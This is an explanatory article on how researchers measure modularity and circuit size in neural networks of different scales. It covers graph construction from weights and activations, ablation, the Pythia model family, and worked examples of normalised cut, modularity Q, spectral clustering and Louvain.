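# Measuring modularity and circuit size in neural networks of different scales

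## What is being compared when networks grow

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. Engineers choose the layout of the units and the training procedure. Training sets the strength of every connection, and nobody assigns a job to any particular unit. A trained network may divide its work among specialised parts or spread each piece of work across most of its units. Researchers want to know which of the two happens as networks get larger.

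Comparisons of networks of different sizes use two main kinds of measure. Graph clustering treats the network as points joined by lines and scores how well the points fall into separate groups. Circuit size is how much of a network must be kept to reproduce one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

A network with separable parts would be easier to understand, because a researcher could study one part at a time, and easier to repair. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) points out that editing one skill of a trained model without damaging the rest presupposes that the model's task divides into separate sub-tasks. If the computation behind a behaviour instead runs through much of the model, analysis takes more resources as the model grows, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the limits of current methods. *A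 Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) started with networks of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, to look for patterns that might hold in larger models. This strategy works only if large models are organised like small ones.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A weight is the strength of one connection, and it can be positive or negative. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer. The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable values, and a model's advertised size ("70 million", "12 billion") is its parameter count.

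Most of the evidence across sizes comes from transformer language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

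Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: for each token, it computes how much weight to give to that token and the ones before it, and adds a mixture of information from them to the stream. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a wider layer of neurons, typically four times as wide, and projects the result back down. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means one unit in that wide layer. Barez and colleagues write a standard layer in two steps:

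*h′ = h + Attn(h)*

*h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)*

Here *h* is the stream as it enters the layer and *Attn(h)* is the summed output of the layer's heads. Because all components add their outputs to the same stream, a head in layer 20 can read what an MLP block added in layer 3 without a dedicated connection between them. A transformer therefore has no predefined map of connections between its components, and anyone who wants to score its clusters must first decide what counts as a connection.

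The choice of unit matters just as much, because "the model uses few parts for this task" is a very different claim when the parts are attention heads and MLP blocks than when they are MLP neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with roughly two to four billion parameters. Each has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

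### Structure and function can come apart

Sun and Guyon found no universally agreed definition of "modular" across the fields that use the word. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system modular when its functions are very strongly confined to their own sub-components, whereas network scientists usually mean a pattern of connections. Two narrower terms separate these meanings. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's units form groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part of a network matters for some tasks or inputs and not for others. A module is a group of units identified by a stated clustering or selection rule, and the label doesn't imply that the group has a particular function.

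A network can have either property without the other. Suppose a tiny network measures the redness and roundness of a piece of fruit, using eight neurons in two layers of four.

Suppose the eight neurons form two halves, each with two neurons from each layer, and no connections run between the halves. Both halves receive the whole picture, every neuron carries some mixture of redness and roundness, and each report is the sum of equal contributions from the two halves. The connections form two perfectly separate clusters, but neither half specialises in redness or roundness. Removing either half would halve the strength of both reports.

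The same network could be rewired so that every neuron in the first layer connects to every neuron in the second, with all sixteen connections the same size. Two first-layer neurons carry redness and the other two carry roundness, and the activations within each pair are always equal. The second-layer neurons for redness receive the redness signals with weights of +1 and +1, and the roundness signals with weights of +1 and −1, which cancel out. The second-layer neurons for roundness have the reverse arrangement. If the two redness neurons are removed from the first layer, the redness output disappears and the roundness output does not change. The network processes the two features entirely separately, but a clustering method that looks only at the sizes of the weights would find no modules.

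A milder form of the first arrangement also appears in networks that learn for themselves. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained pairs of modules with 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit, and the pair had to output one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). This requires a module to get only one bit of information from its partner. They varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. This fraction determines the network's modularity Q, a score for how far connections concentrate inside groups compared with chance. Here Q equals *(1 − p) / 2(1 + p)* and has a maximum of 0.5. The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections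 remain. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum.

Larger modules could be less specialised in these networks. When both modules received both digits, they divided the labour only when each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. A larger module may have room to do the whole task. A toy network with two modules cannot show what happens in a language model, but it does give a good reason not to assume that growth favours division of labour.

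### Ablation

Researchers usually test function in real networks by removing neurons, as in the invented network. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what the model loses. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model with the component's activations set to zero and records the drop in accuracy on some task.

The drop in accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because ablating any large enough set of components will hurt a model. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a random set of components from outside the studied set, matched in number and kind. They subtract the accuracy after ablating the studied set from the accuracy after ablating the random set, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 90 per cent intact, 80 per cent without the random set and 35 per cent without the studied set, the result is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5. A result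 near zero would mean the studied set mattered no more than a random set of the same size.

Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. If a component's output normally stays near some other value, setting it to zero puts the rest of the model in an unfamiliar state. Some researchers insert the component's average activation instead, and Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they did so. Others insert the activation from a corrupted input, a prompt changed slightly so that the right answer is different. With any replacement, a small loss does not prove that the component had no effect, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. This is known as self-repair or the hydra effect, and Barez and colleagues list it among the factors that affect how well such interventions work.

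### Four questions inside one

"Does a network specialise with scale?" runs together at least four questions.

One property researchers compare is structural modularity, or how strongly a network's connections cluster. They score it without reference to any task, using either Q or the normalised cut, which measures how much connection weight leaves each group.

Another property is whether single neurons respond selectively. A neuron might be active at the word "blue" and almost nowhere else, or it might be polysemantic, responding strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader. A network could have only selective neurons and no clusters, or clusters and no selective neurons.

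Another question is whether a model uses few components for a given task. Researchers usually study this by finding a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on the task, and measuring the circuit's size as a count or as a fraction of the model.

Finally, networks can be compared by whether different tasks use different components. A small circuit does not guarantee this, because the same small set of components might serve every task. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks, for six tasks in five models. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. With single neurons as the units, the gaps were 29.4 and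 26.8 points. The same models therefore look largely shared across tasks when the units are heads and MLP blocks, but fairly specialised when they are neurons. The work is a preprint, and its models span too narrow a range of sizes to show a trend. But in any comparison across sizes that does not fix the unit first, an apparent difference in specialisation could come from the choice of unit.

A larger model can easily move towards specialisation on one of these questions and away from it on another. Here is an invented pair of models, each of which performs the same two tasks:

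| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the model | 100 | 1,000 |
| Components each task uses | 30 | 60 |
| Components both tasks use | 10 | 40 |
| Share of the model each task uses | 30% | 6% |
| Overlap (used by both ÷ used by either) | 20% | 50% |

Each task's circuit has twice as many components in the large model as in the small one, but it occupies a much smaller share of the model. The smaller share looks like specialisation, although the two tasks now have half of their combined components in common, which seems to indicate less specialisation.

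A circuit can take up a smaller share of a larger network and still contain more connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a preprint, reports that the circuits for one task keep 29 to 32 per cent of the connections in a 70-million-parameter model and 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, a tenfold fall in share. But the smaller model has 54 attention heads and MLP blocks in total and the larger has 408, so the number of possible pairs of components grows nearly sixtyfold. If the connections run between heads and blocks, the larger model's circuit probably contains several times as many of them.

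In the preprint *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with closely matching activity in independently trained language models, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times the neurons would have only three to five times as many matched ones. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest, a growing share of the total, stayed less selective. Whether neurons become more selective on average therefore depends on which ones are included.

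### Why the comparison needs a family of models

Differences in modularity or circuit size between two models can't be attributed to model size if the models also differ in other ways. An older small model and a newer large one have usually been trained on different text, for different lengths of time, and with different architectures, any of which could change how computation is divided among a network's parts.

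To remove most of these differences, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia, a family of open language models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order and with the same batch size. The team saved 154 checkpoints (copies made partway through training) of each model, and trained a second set of eight on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. None of the other families they surveyed, including GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, met all their requirements for public data, a known training order and consistent design. Pythia has since become the usual test bed for this kind of work. For example, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows four tasks through Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

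Training all the Pythia models on the same text is a good but incomplete control. The models differ in shape as well as size. Pythia-410M has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), while the larger Pythia-1B has only 128 (16 layers of 8). A circuit may therefore have fewer heads in Pythia-1B because the model has fewer available. The size labels are also slightly misleading because they include the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving those tables out, which makes the largest model about 600 times the size of the smallest, rather than about 170 times as the labels suggest. Because every model trains on the same amount of text, smaller models also get more training relative to their size, with over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 25 for the largest.

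Models trained on the same amount of text can also differ in skill. On the task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Pythia-70M's top answer was right between 30 and 67 per cent of the time, depending on how common the words were, while every larger model scored at least 92.9 per cent. Pythia-70M has the bigger circuit but often fails at the task, so part of the tenfold fall in circuit share may reflect competence instead of size.

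Differences between model sizes can also be due to chance, because two training runs of the same size can turn out differently. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the Pythia family with ten runs from different random seeds at each of five sizes, so researchers can check whether the gap between two sizes exceeds the gap between two runs of the same size. These extra runs stop at 410 million parameters. Each larger size has only one run on the full text and one on the de-duplicated text, so a difference between Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B could be partly due to chance.

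## Turning a trained network into a graph

Every clustering score describes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. A trained network doesn't come with a graph, so a researcher has to decide what the nodes are, which pairs share an edge and how strong each edge is. Different choices can lead researchers to find different modules in the same network.

### The weight graph

The most direct way to get edges is to take them from the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this for networks that classify images. Their simplest networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each neuron becomes a node, and so does each input pixel and each output. Two nodes in adjacent layers share an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them:

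*A_ij = A_ji = |w_ij|*

All other entries of the table *A* are zero. A weight of −0.8 becomes an undirected edge of weight 0.8. One of these networks has 784 input pixels, four layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, which makes 1,818 nodes and about 400,000 edges. The team also pruned its networks, setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero late in training. A neuron that loses all its connections drops out of the graph.

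A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. The neurons that apply one filter at different positions form a channel, and because they share their weights, Filan and colleagues treat the whole channel as one node. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the slice of the filter that links them, which has nine weights if the filter is 3 by 3. Using the square root of the summed squares instead gave similar results. They leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end, so the score covers only the layers in between.

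Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's output using a running mean and standard deviation and then multiplies it by a learned factor, γ. This changes the effect of each weight. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a γ of 1, a weight of 0.5 into it has the same effect as a weight of 5 without normalisation. Filan and colleagues therefore multiply the weights into each channel by its γ and divide them by its standard deviation. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) makes the same correction and also covers networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it. It counts a unit that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each of them.

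Transformers such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which is harder to build into the weights because it recalculates the mean and standard deviation for every token. Wang (2026), in the preprint *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, builds the fixed parts of the operation into the weights that read from the residual stream and leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking of the edges into any one component, because the missing factor multiplies all of them equally, but it makes the strength of a path through several components uncertain, because the factor varies with the input at every step.

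### What the weight graph leaves out

Filan et al. and Hod et al. both use spectral clustering, which groups nodes using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. This method needs edges with no negative values. Dropping the signs makes a connection that suppresses a neuron look the same as one that excites it. It also hides cancellation, as in the rewired fruit network, where connections whose signals cancel out still appear as full-strength edges.

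The graph also omits biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. A large negative bias can keep a neuron inactive on every input, but the neuron would still have all its edges in the graph. Similarly, a corner pixel that is black in every training image has as many edges as a pixel in the centre.

Both problems arise because the weight graph does not reflect what the network does with actual inputs. This is also its main advantage, because nobody has to choose test inputs and the graph can't vary with that choice.

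### Graphs built from behaviour

Hod and colleagues compared the weight graph with one built from activations. They ran each network on a validation set and computed the Spearman correlation for each pair of neurons, which measures how closely the ranking of inputs by one neuron's activation matches the ranking by the other's. The edge weight is the square of this correlation. They used ranks because neurons in a non-linear network need not be linearly related.

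They took the activations from just before the ReLU, a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They reasoned that a very negative value may indicate that a feature is clearly absent, and the ReLU would erase the difference between "clearly absent" and "slightly absent".

The correlation graph can join any two neurons, including neurons in the same layer or several layers apart, so it has many more edges than a weight graph. Squaring the correlations removes their signs, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions get the same edge as two that always move together. The edges also depend on the data. If most photographs of ships in the validation set have blue backgrounds, a neuron that responds to hulls and a neuron that responds to blue will have a strong edge between them, even if neither affects the other.

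Parts of a network can also be compared by their gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the network's error. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) took one weight matrix at a time and treated the neurons on its two sides as nodes. They built one graph from the weights and another from the average cosine similarity of the parameters' gradients, reasoning that weights that change together probably belong to the same circuit. They used the graphs to divide the neurons into groups, then scored the groups by the share of squared weight on connections within them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this share was only about 60 per cent for two groups, compared with 50 per cent for a random division. The gradient graph produced somewhat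 better groups than the weight graph, but they were still heavily entangled. The graph used to find the groups differs from the one used to score them, so a reader has to check both.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

Two units can be similar in what activates them or in how they affect the output. Suppose two units in a digit classifier both respond to a vertical stroke, but one raises the network's score for 1 and the other its score for 4. They are similar when compared upstream, by the inputs that activate them, but different when compared downstream, by their effects on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the choice of comparison affects which modules a researcher finds.

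They used two upstream measures. One is the covariance of two units' activity over *K* inputs, with the sign dropped:

*S_ij = | Σ (h_i − mean of h_i)(h_j − mean of h_j) | / (K − 1)*

Here *h_i* is the activity of unit *i*, and the sum runs over the inputs. The other measure compares the units' sensitivity to the input, that is, whether small changes to the same pixels would change both units' activity.

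The two downstream measures are based on the units' effects. One measures how similarly small changes to the two units would change the network's outputs. The other uses the second derivative of the network's error with respect to both units' activity, which is large when the effect of changing one unit depends on the activity of the other.

Each of the four measures also has a normalised version:

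*Ŝ_ij = S_ij / √(S_ii · S_jj)*

This stops a few highly variable units from dominating the graph. Applying it to covariance gives the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. There are eight measures in all.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 64 units. They used 30 settings of regularisation, a group of methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They discarded 21 networks with an accuracy below 80 per cent, leaving 249. For every hidden layer and every measure, they built a 64-node graph, removed each unit's similarity to itself, and searched for the division with the highest modularity Q. The search split groups until Q stopped rising, then tried moving single units between groups. It could produce any number of groups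 but rarely produced more than six.

The upstream measures usually produced similar groupings of units, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results. Normalising made little difference on average. Two researchers could therefore find equally clear modules in the same layer but group its units differently, because one used an upstream measure and the other a downstream measure.

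The agreement within each family is also weaker evidence than it appears. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it can't be a sign of learned modules. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training and was low in networks with weak regularisation. All the networks were small, and Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that recognising MNIST digits has a meaningful modular solution. We can't tell from these results whether the same mismatch holds in a language model.

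Any similarity graph can get a high Q because the units in each cluster are near-copies of one another, even if there is no division of labour between clusters. Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, would spread functions across many units and so lower Q. Instead it raised Q more than either of the other two forms of regularisation they tried, while the number of groups hardly changed. They think dropout turns units into near-copies, perhaps so that a copy can stand in when a unit is off. They also doubt that Q's baseline for chance, which comes from graphs with random connections, is right for graphs of similar behaviour.

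### Attention heads as nodes

Large transformers have too many neurons for most of these graphs to be practical. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. Counting only pairs whose members are in different layers, that makes 9,504 pairs of heads and about 623 million pairs of neurons. Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion such pairs of neurons. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable on large image classifiers, probably because of the networks' size, and used 100 random starting points for one step instead of the usual ten.

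Heads are also easier to check because researchers have identified what some of them do. Induction heads, for example, copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a clustering method groups such heads together, researchers can compare the group with the heads' known functions.

No single weight joins two heads, so Wang measures how far the directions in which one component writes to the residual stream overlap with those that a later component reads:

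*C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)*

*W* is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, *R* is the matrix through which the later one reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For heads, *C* is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced. *C* is zero when the later component can't read anything the earlier one writes. For two neurons, *C* is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writing direction and the reading direction. Random orientations give an average *C*² of exactly 1 divided by the width of the stream, so each edge has a known chance level. Wang used these scores to divide GPT-2's heads into communities.

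The graph shows which routes the weights allow, but not which ones the model uses on a given prompt. Attribution graphs, by contrast, trace the components involved in a single behaviour. Another preprint, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), builds graphs from interaction scores between pairs of heads in Qwen, a family of open language models. The graph for Qwen3-14B-Base was more spread out than the graphs for smaller Qwen models. This comparison is a side analysis, and the larger model's extra layers and heads could spread out the graph by themselves.

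Using whole heads as nodes hides differences within each head. A head might do different jobs on different inputs, but a standard clustering method puts it in a single group. A head also uses what it reads in three ways: as a query (what to look for), as a key (what other tokens can match) and as a value (what to pass on). Wang scores each use separately and finds that in the smallest GPT-2, 55 per cent of pairs of heads are coupled well above chance through keys, while 65 per cent are coupled well below chance through values. A single edge that averaged the two scores would lose this difference.

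A graph of heads also leaves out the MLP neurons. Wang found 140,927 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.2, when chance would produce about 14. On ordinary text, the activations of the most strongly coupled pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. But summarising the same scores by layer makes connections between neurons look close to chance, because the strong pairs are a small fraction of the total. Coarse nodes can therefore make a network look less organised than it is. They can also make it look more shared, as they did in Li and Subramani's ablations. Even neurons may be too coarse, since a polysemantic neuron also has to go in one group.

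### The rescaling problem

In a network with ReLUs, many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.2 and 0.3, a bias of 0.1 and one outgoing weight of 4. If its inputs are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9. The ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive, so the neuron contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the next layer.

If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the sum becomes 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the contribution is still 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. This rescaling doesn't change the contribution for any input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

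The weight graph changes a great deal:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming edges | 0.2 and 0.3 | 2 and 3 |
| Outgoing edge | 4 | 0.4 |
| Outgoing share of the neuron's total edge weight | 89% | 7% |

A clustering algorithm is likely to group the original neuron with the neuron it feeds, and the rescaled one with the neurons that feed it. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled independently, so a network with 1,024 of them, like the perceptrons that Filan and colleagues trained, has a vast number of possible weight graphs for the same function.

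Training affects these scales systematically. For example, a penalty on squared weights is lowest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large overall. So two networks that process information in the same way can get different scores because they were trained differently. The same could happen with a small network and a large one if training leaves them with different balances of incoming and outgoing weights.

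Filan and colleagues ran into the problem when they added a training penalty for networks that are hard to cluster. A network could have reduced the penalty by rescaling its neurons to push more weights towards zero, without actually becoming more modular. After each training step, they therefore rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. With this rescaling, both versions of the neuron in the example have incoming weights of about 0.76 and 1.13 and an outgoing weight of about 1.06. Filan and colleagues describe this step only for the experiments with the penalty. Their general definition of the graph uses the weights unchanged, apart from the correction for batch normalisation.

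That correction solves part of the problem. If someone multiplies a channel's incoming weights by 10, its standard deviation also rises tenfold, and the corrected weights stay the same. But someone could still multiply γ and the constant that batch normalisation adds by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10, which would change the graph but not the network's function. The score that Golechha and colleagues use is especially sensitive to scale because it squares the weights. Within a single matrix, a neuron whose incoming weights are ten times as large as another's counts a hundred times as much.

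Behavioural graphs can avoid the problem. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 doesn't change the ranking of inputs by activation, so the Spearman correlations used by Hod and colleagues stay the same. The raw similarity measures used by Lange and colleagues change with scale, but the normalised versions don't, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

Wang's score is also unaffected, because it divides by the size of both matrices. This matters for heads, where doubling the weights that produce a head's values and halving its output weights doesn't change the model's output. (The exact ReLU trick doesn't work on the MLP neurons of GPT-2 or Pythia, which use a smoother activation function.) The drawback of dividing by size is that a head that writes very little to the stream can have edges as strong as those of a head that writes a lot.

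No single normalisation recovers the "true" strength of a connection. Fixing the size of either the incoming or the outgoing weights makes equivalent networks produce the same graph, but the two choices give different graphs. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need to use the same normalisation throughout.

### The main kinds of graph

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Data needed | What a cluster would mean |
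|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | Neurons or channels | Absolute weights between adjacent layers | None | Units with strong connections to one another |
| Correlation graph | Neurons or channels | Squared rank correlation of activations | Sample inputs | Units that rise and fall together, or in opposition |
| Gradient graph | Neurons on either side of one weight matrix | Similarity of gradients during training | Training data | Neurons whose connecting weights change together |
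| Upstream similarity graph | Units in one layer | Covariance, or shared sensitivity to the input | Sample inputs | Units that respond to the same things, possibly near-copies |
| Downstream similarity graph | Units in one layer | Similar effects on the output, or joint effects on the error | Sample inputs, with correct answers if the measure uses the error | Units that influence the same outputs, or whose effects depend on one another |
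| Head graph from weights | Attention heads | Overlap between what one head writes and another reads | None | Heads that are well placed to pass information to one another |

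## How normalised cut and modularity Q are computed

After building a graph, a researcher divides its nodes into groups and scores the division. Most studies of neural networks use either the normalised cut (n-cut), which is low when the groups are well separated, or modularity Q, which is high when they are.

We can compute normalised cut and Q by hand for a toy network of six neurons, with A1 and A2 in the first layer, B1 and B2 in the second, and C1 and C2 in the third. Each neuron connects to both neurons in the next layer. The four straight-through weights (A1 to B1, B1 to C1, A2 to B2 and B2 to C2) are 1, and the four cross weights are 0.1, so the total weight is 4.4. The obvious division is into two columns, one with A1, B1 and C1 and the other with A2, B2 and C2.

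### Normalised cut

The formula, in the form that Filan and colleagues use, is

*n-cut = Σ_g cut(g) / vol(g)*

The sum runs over the groups *g*. The numerator, *cut(g)*, is the total weight of the edges that join a node in the group to a node outside it. The denominator, *vol(g)*, is the group's volume, the sum of its nodes' degrees. A node's degree, *d_i*, is the total weight of its edges.

In the toy network, neurons in the first and last layers have a degree of 1.1 and those in the middle layer have a degree of 2.2, so each column has a volume of 1.1 + 2.2 + 1.1 = 4.4. The four cross edges all run between the two columns, so each column has a cut of 0.4. Each column contributes 0.4 / 4.4, or about 0.09, and the n-cut is the sum of the two contributions, about 0.18.

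Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains the n-cut using a random walk. The walk starts at a neuron in one column, chosen with probability proportional to its degree, and follows one of its edges, chosen with probability proportional to the edge's weight. It ends in the other column 9 per cent of the time. The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the probability of leaving the group in one such step.

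Dividing by volume keeps trivial cuts from scoring well. An algorithm that only minimised the weight it cut would often split off a single weakly connected node. Under n-cut, a single node scores 1, the worst possible value for a group, because all its edge weight goes to nodes outside the group.

With *k* groups, the n-cut can range from 0 to *k*, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing *k*. Filan and colleagues use 12 groups. Before training, their multilayer perceptrons had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so on average 85 to 87 per cent of a group's weight was on connections to other groups.

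### Modularity Q

Newman and Girvan introduced Q in 2004. For a weighted graph, it is

*Q = (1 / 2m) Σ_ij [A_ij − d_i d_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)*

Here *A_ij* is the weight of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, *d_i* and *d_j* are their degrees, and *m* is the total weight of all the edges. Node *i* belongs to group *c_i*, and *δ* is 1 if both nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The formula uses 2*m* rather than *m* because the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

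The term *d_i d_j / 2m* is the weight we would expect between two nodes if connections were placed at random but every node kept its degree. For A1 and B1 it is 1.1 × 2.2 / 8.8, or 0.275. Their actual weight is 1, so putting them in the same group raises Q. A1 and B2 also have an expected weight of 0.275, but their actual weight is 0.1, so putting them in the same group lowers Q.

The same formula is easier to use one group at a time:

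*Q = Σ_g [inside(g) / m − (vol(g) / 2m)²]*

The weight inside each column is 2, so the first term is 2 / 4.4 = 0.455. The second term is (4.4 / 8.8)² = 0.25. The difference is 0.205 for each column, so Q is about 0.41. The columns contain 91 per cent of the connection weight, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Here are both scores for some other divisions of the same six neurons:

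| Division | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| First two layers against the last | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| Every neuron alone | 6 | −0.19 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a single group always has a perfect n-cut because no weight can leave it, so a researcher who uses n-cut has to set the number of groups in advance. Q is zero for a single group, so an algorithm can choose the number of groups by maximising Q.

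When all the groups have the same volume, the two scores carry the same information:

*Q = 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k*

For the columns, Q is 1 − 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41. Q can't exceed 0.5 for two equal groups or 0.8 for five, so a Q of 0.4 is close to the maximum for two groups but only half the maximum for five.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem. The version that Filan and colleagues use has four steps:

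1. Compute the graph Laplacian, *L = D − A*, where *A* is the table of edge weights and *D* is a table with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then divide each row by that node's degree to get the normalised Laplacian.
2. Find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each node, that the matrix multiplies by a constant, and the constant is its eigenvalue.
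3. Treat each node's entries in the *k* eigenvectors as its coordinates, so that every node becomes a point in *k*-dimensional space.
4. Sort the points into *k* clusters with k-means. This algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

The eigenvectors help because of what the Laplacian measures. If we give each node *i* a number *f_i*, the Laplacian can be used to compute

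*½ Σ_ij A_ij (f_i − f_j)²*

This is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. If every node in a group had to have exactly the same number, choosing the best numbers would be as hard as minimising the n-cut. Allowing any numbers turns the problem into a standard calculation, whose solution is the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

For the toy network, the first eigenvector gives all six neurons the same number and has an eigenvalue of 0. The second gives +1 to one column and −1 to the other, so k-means easily separates them. The second eigenvalue is 0.18, the same as the n-cut of the columns. No division into two groups can have an n-cut below the second eigenvalue, so dividing the neurons by column gives the lowest possible n-cut.

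Results on larger graphs are rarely this neat, and von Luxburg stresses that spectral clustering has no guarantee of quality. Her counterexample is a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing, and it uses a related score that measures a group's size by its number of nodes. With 400 nodes, the best division cuts two edges, but spectral clustering splits the ladder lengthwise and cuts 100, which makes its score 50 times worse. K-means adds some uncertainty because its result depends on where the centres start, so researchers run it from several random starting points.

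Filan and colleagues chose 12 groups in advance, and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 but not with 2. Some of their networks had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost completely detached from the rest. Dividing a network into these small groups and one giant group leaves hardly any weight between groups, even though most of the network hasn't been divided. The team retrained these networks until the score was clearly above zero. This was sensible, but their published scores therefore leave out some of the networks they trained.

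### Louvain

Maximising Q exactly is also NP-hard. The most common approximate method is Louvain, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It alternates between moving single nodes and merging groups.

At the start, every node has a group to itself. The algorithm takes the nodes one at a time and works out how much Q would change if the node joined each of its neighbours' groups. The node joins the group with the largest gain, or stays where it is if no move would raise Q. The algorithm goes through the nodes repeatedly until no single move helps. For a node *i* that is alone, the gain from joining group *g* is

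*ΔQ = w(i, g) / m − d_i · vol(g) / 2m²*

where *w(i, g)* is the total weight of the edges between the node and the group. The first term is the share of weight that the move brings inside a group, and the second is the share that chance would bring.

In the toy example, A1 gains 0.227 − 0.063 = 0.165 by joining B1 and would lose 0.04 by joining B2, so it joins B1. A2 joins B2 for the same reason. C1 then gains 0.134 by joining A1 and B1, and C2 joins the other pair, which produces the two columns.

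In the second phase, each group becomes a single node. The edges between two groups become one edge with their combined weight, and the edges inside a group become a loop from the new node to itself. The algorithm then repeats the first phase on this smaller graph and alternates between the two phases until Q stops rising, so the user doesn't have to specify the number of groups. The toy graph now has two nodes joined by an edge of weight 0.4. Merging them would reduce Q from 0.41 to 0, so the algorithm stops at two groups.

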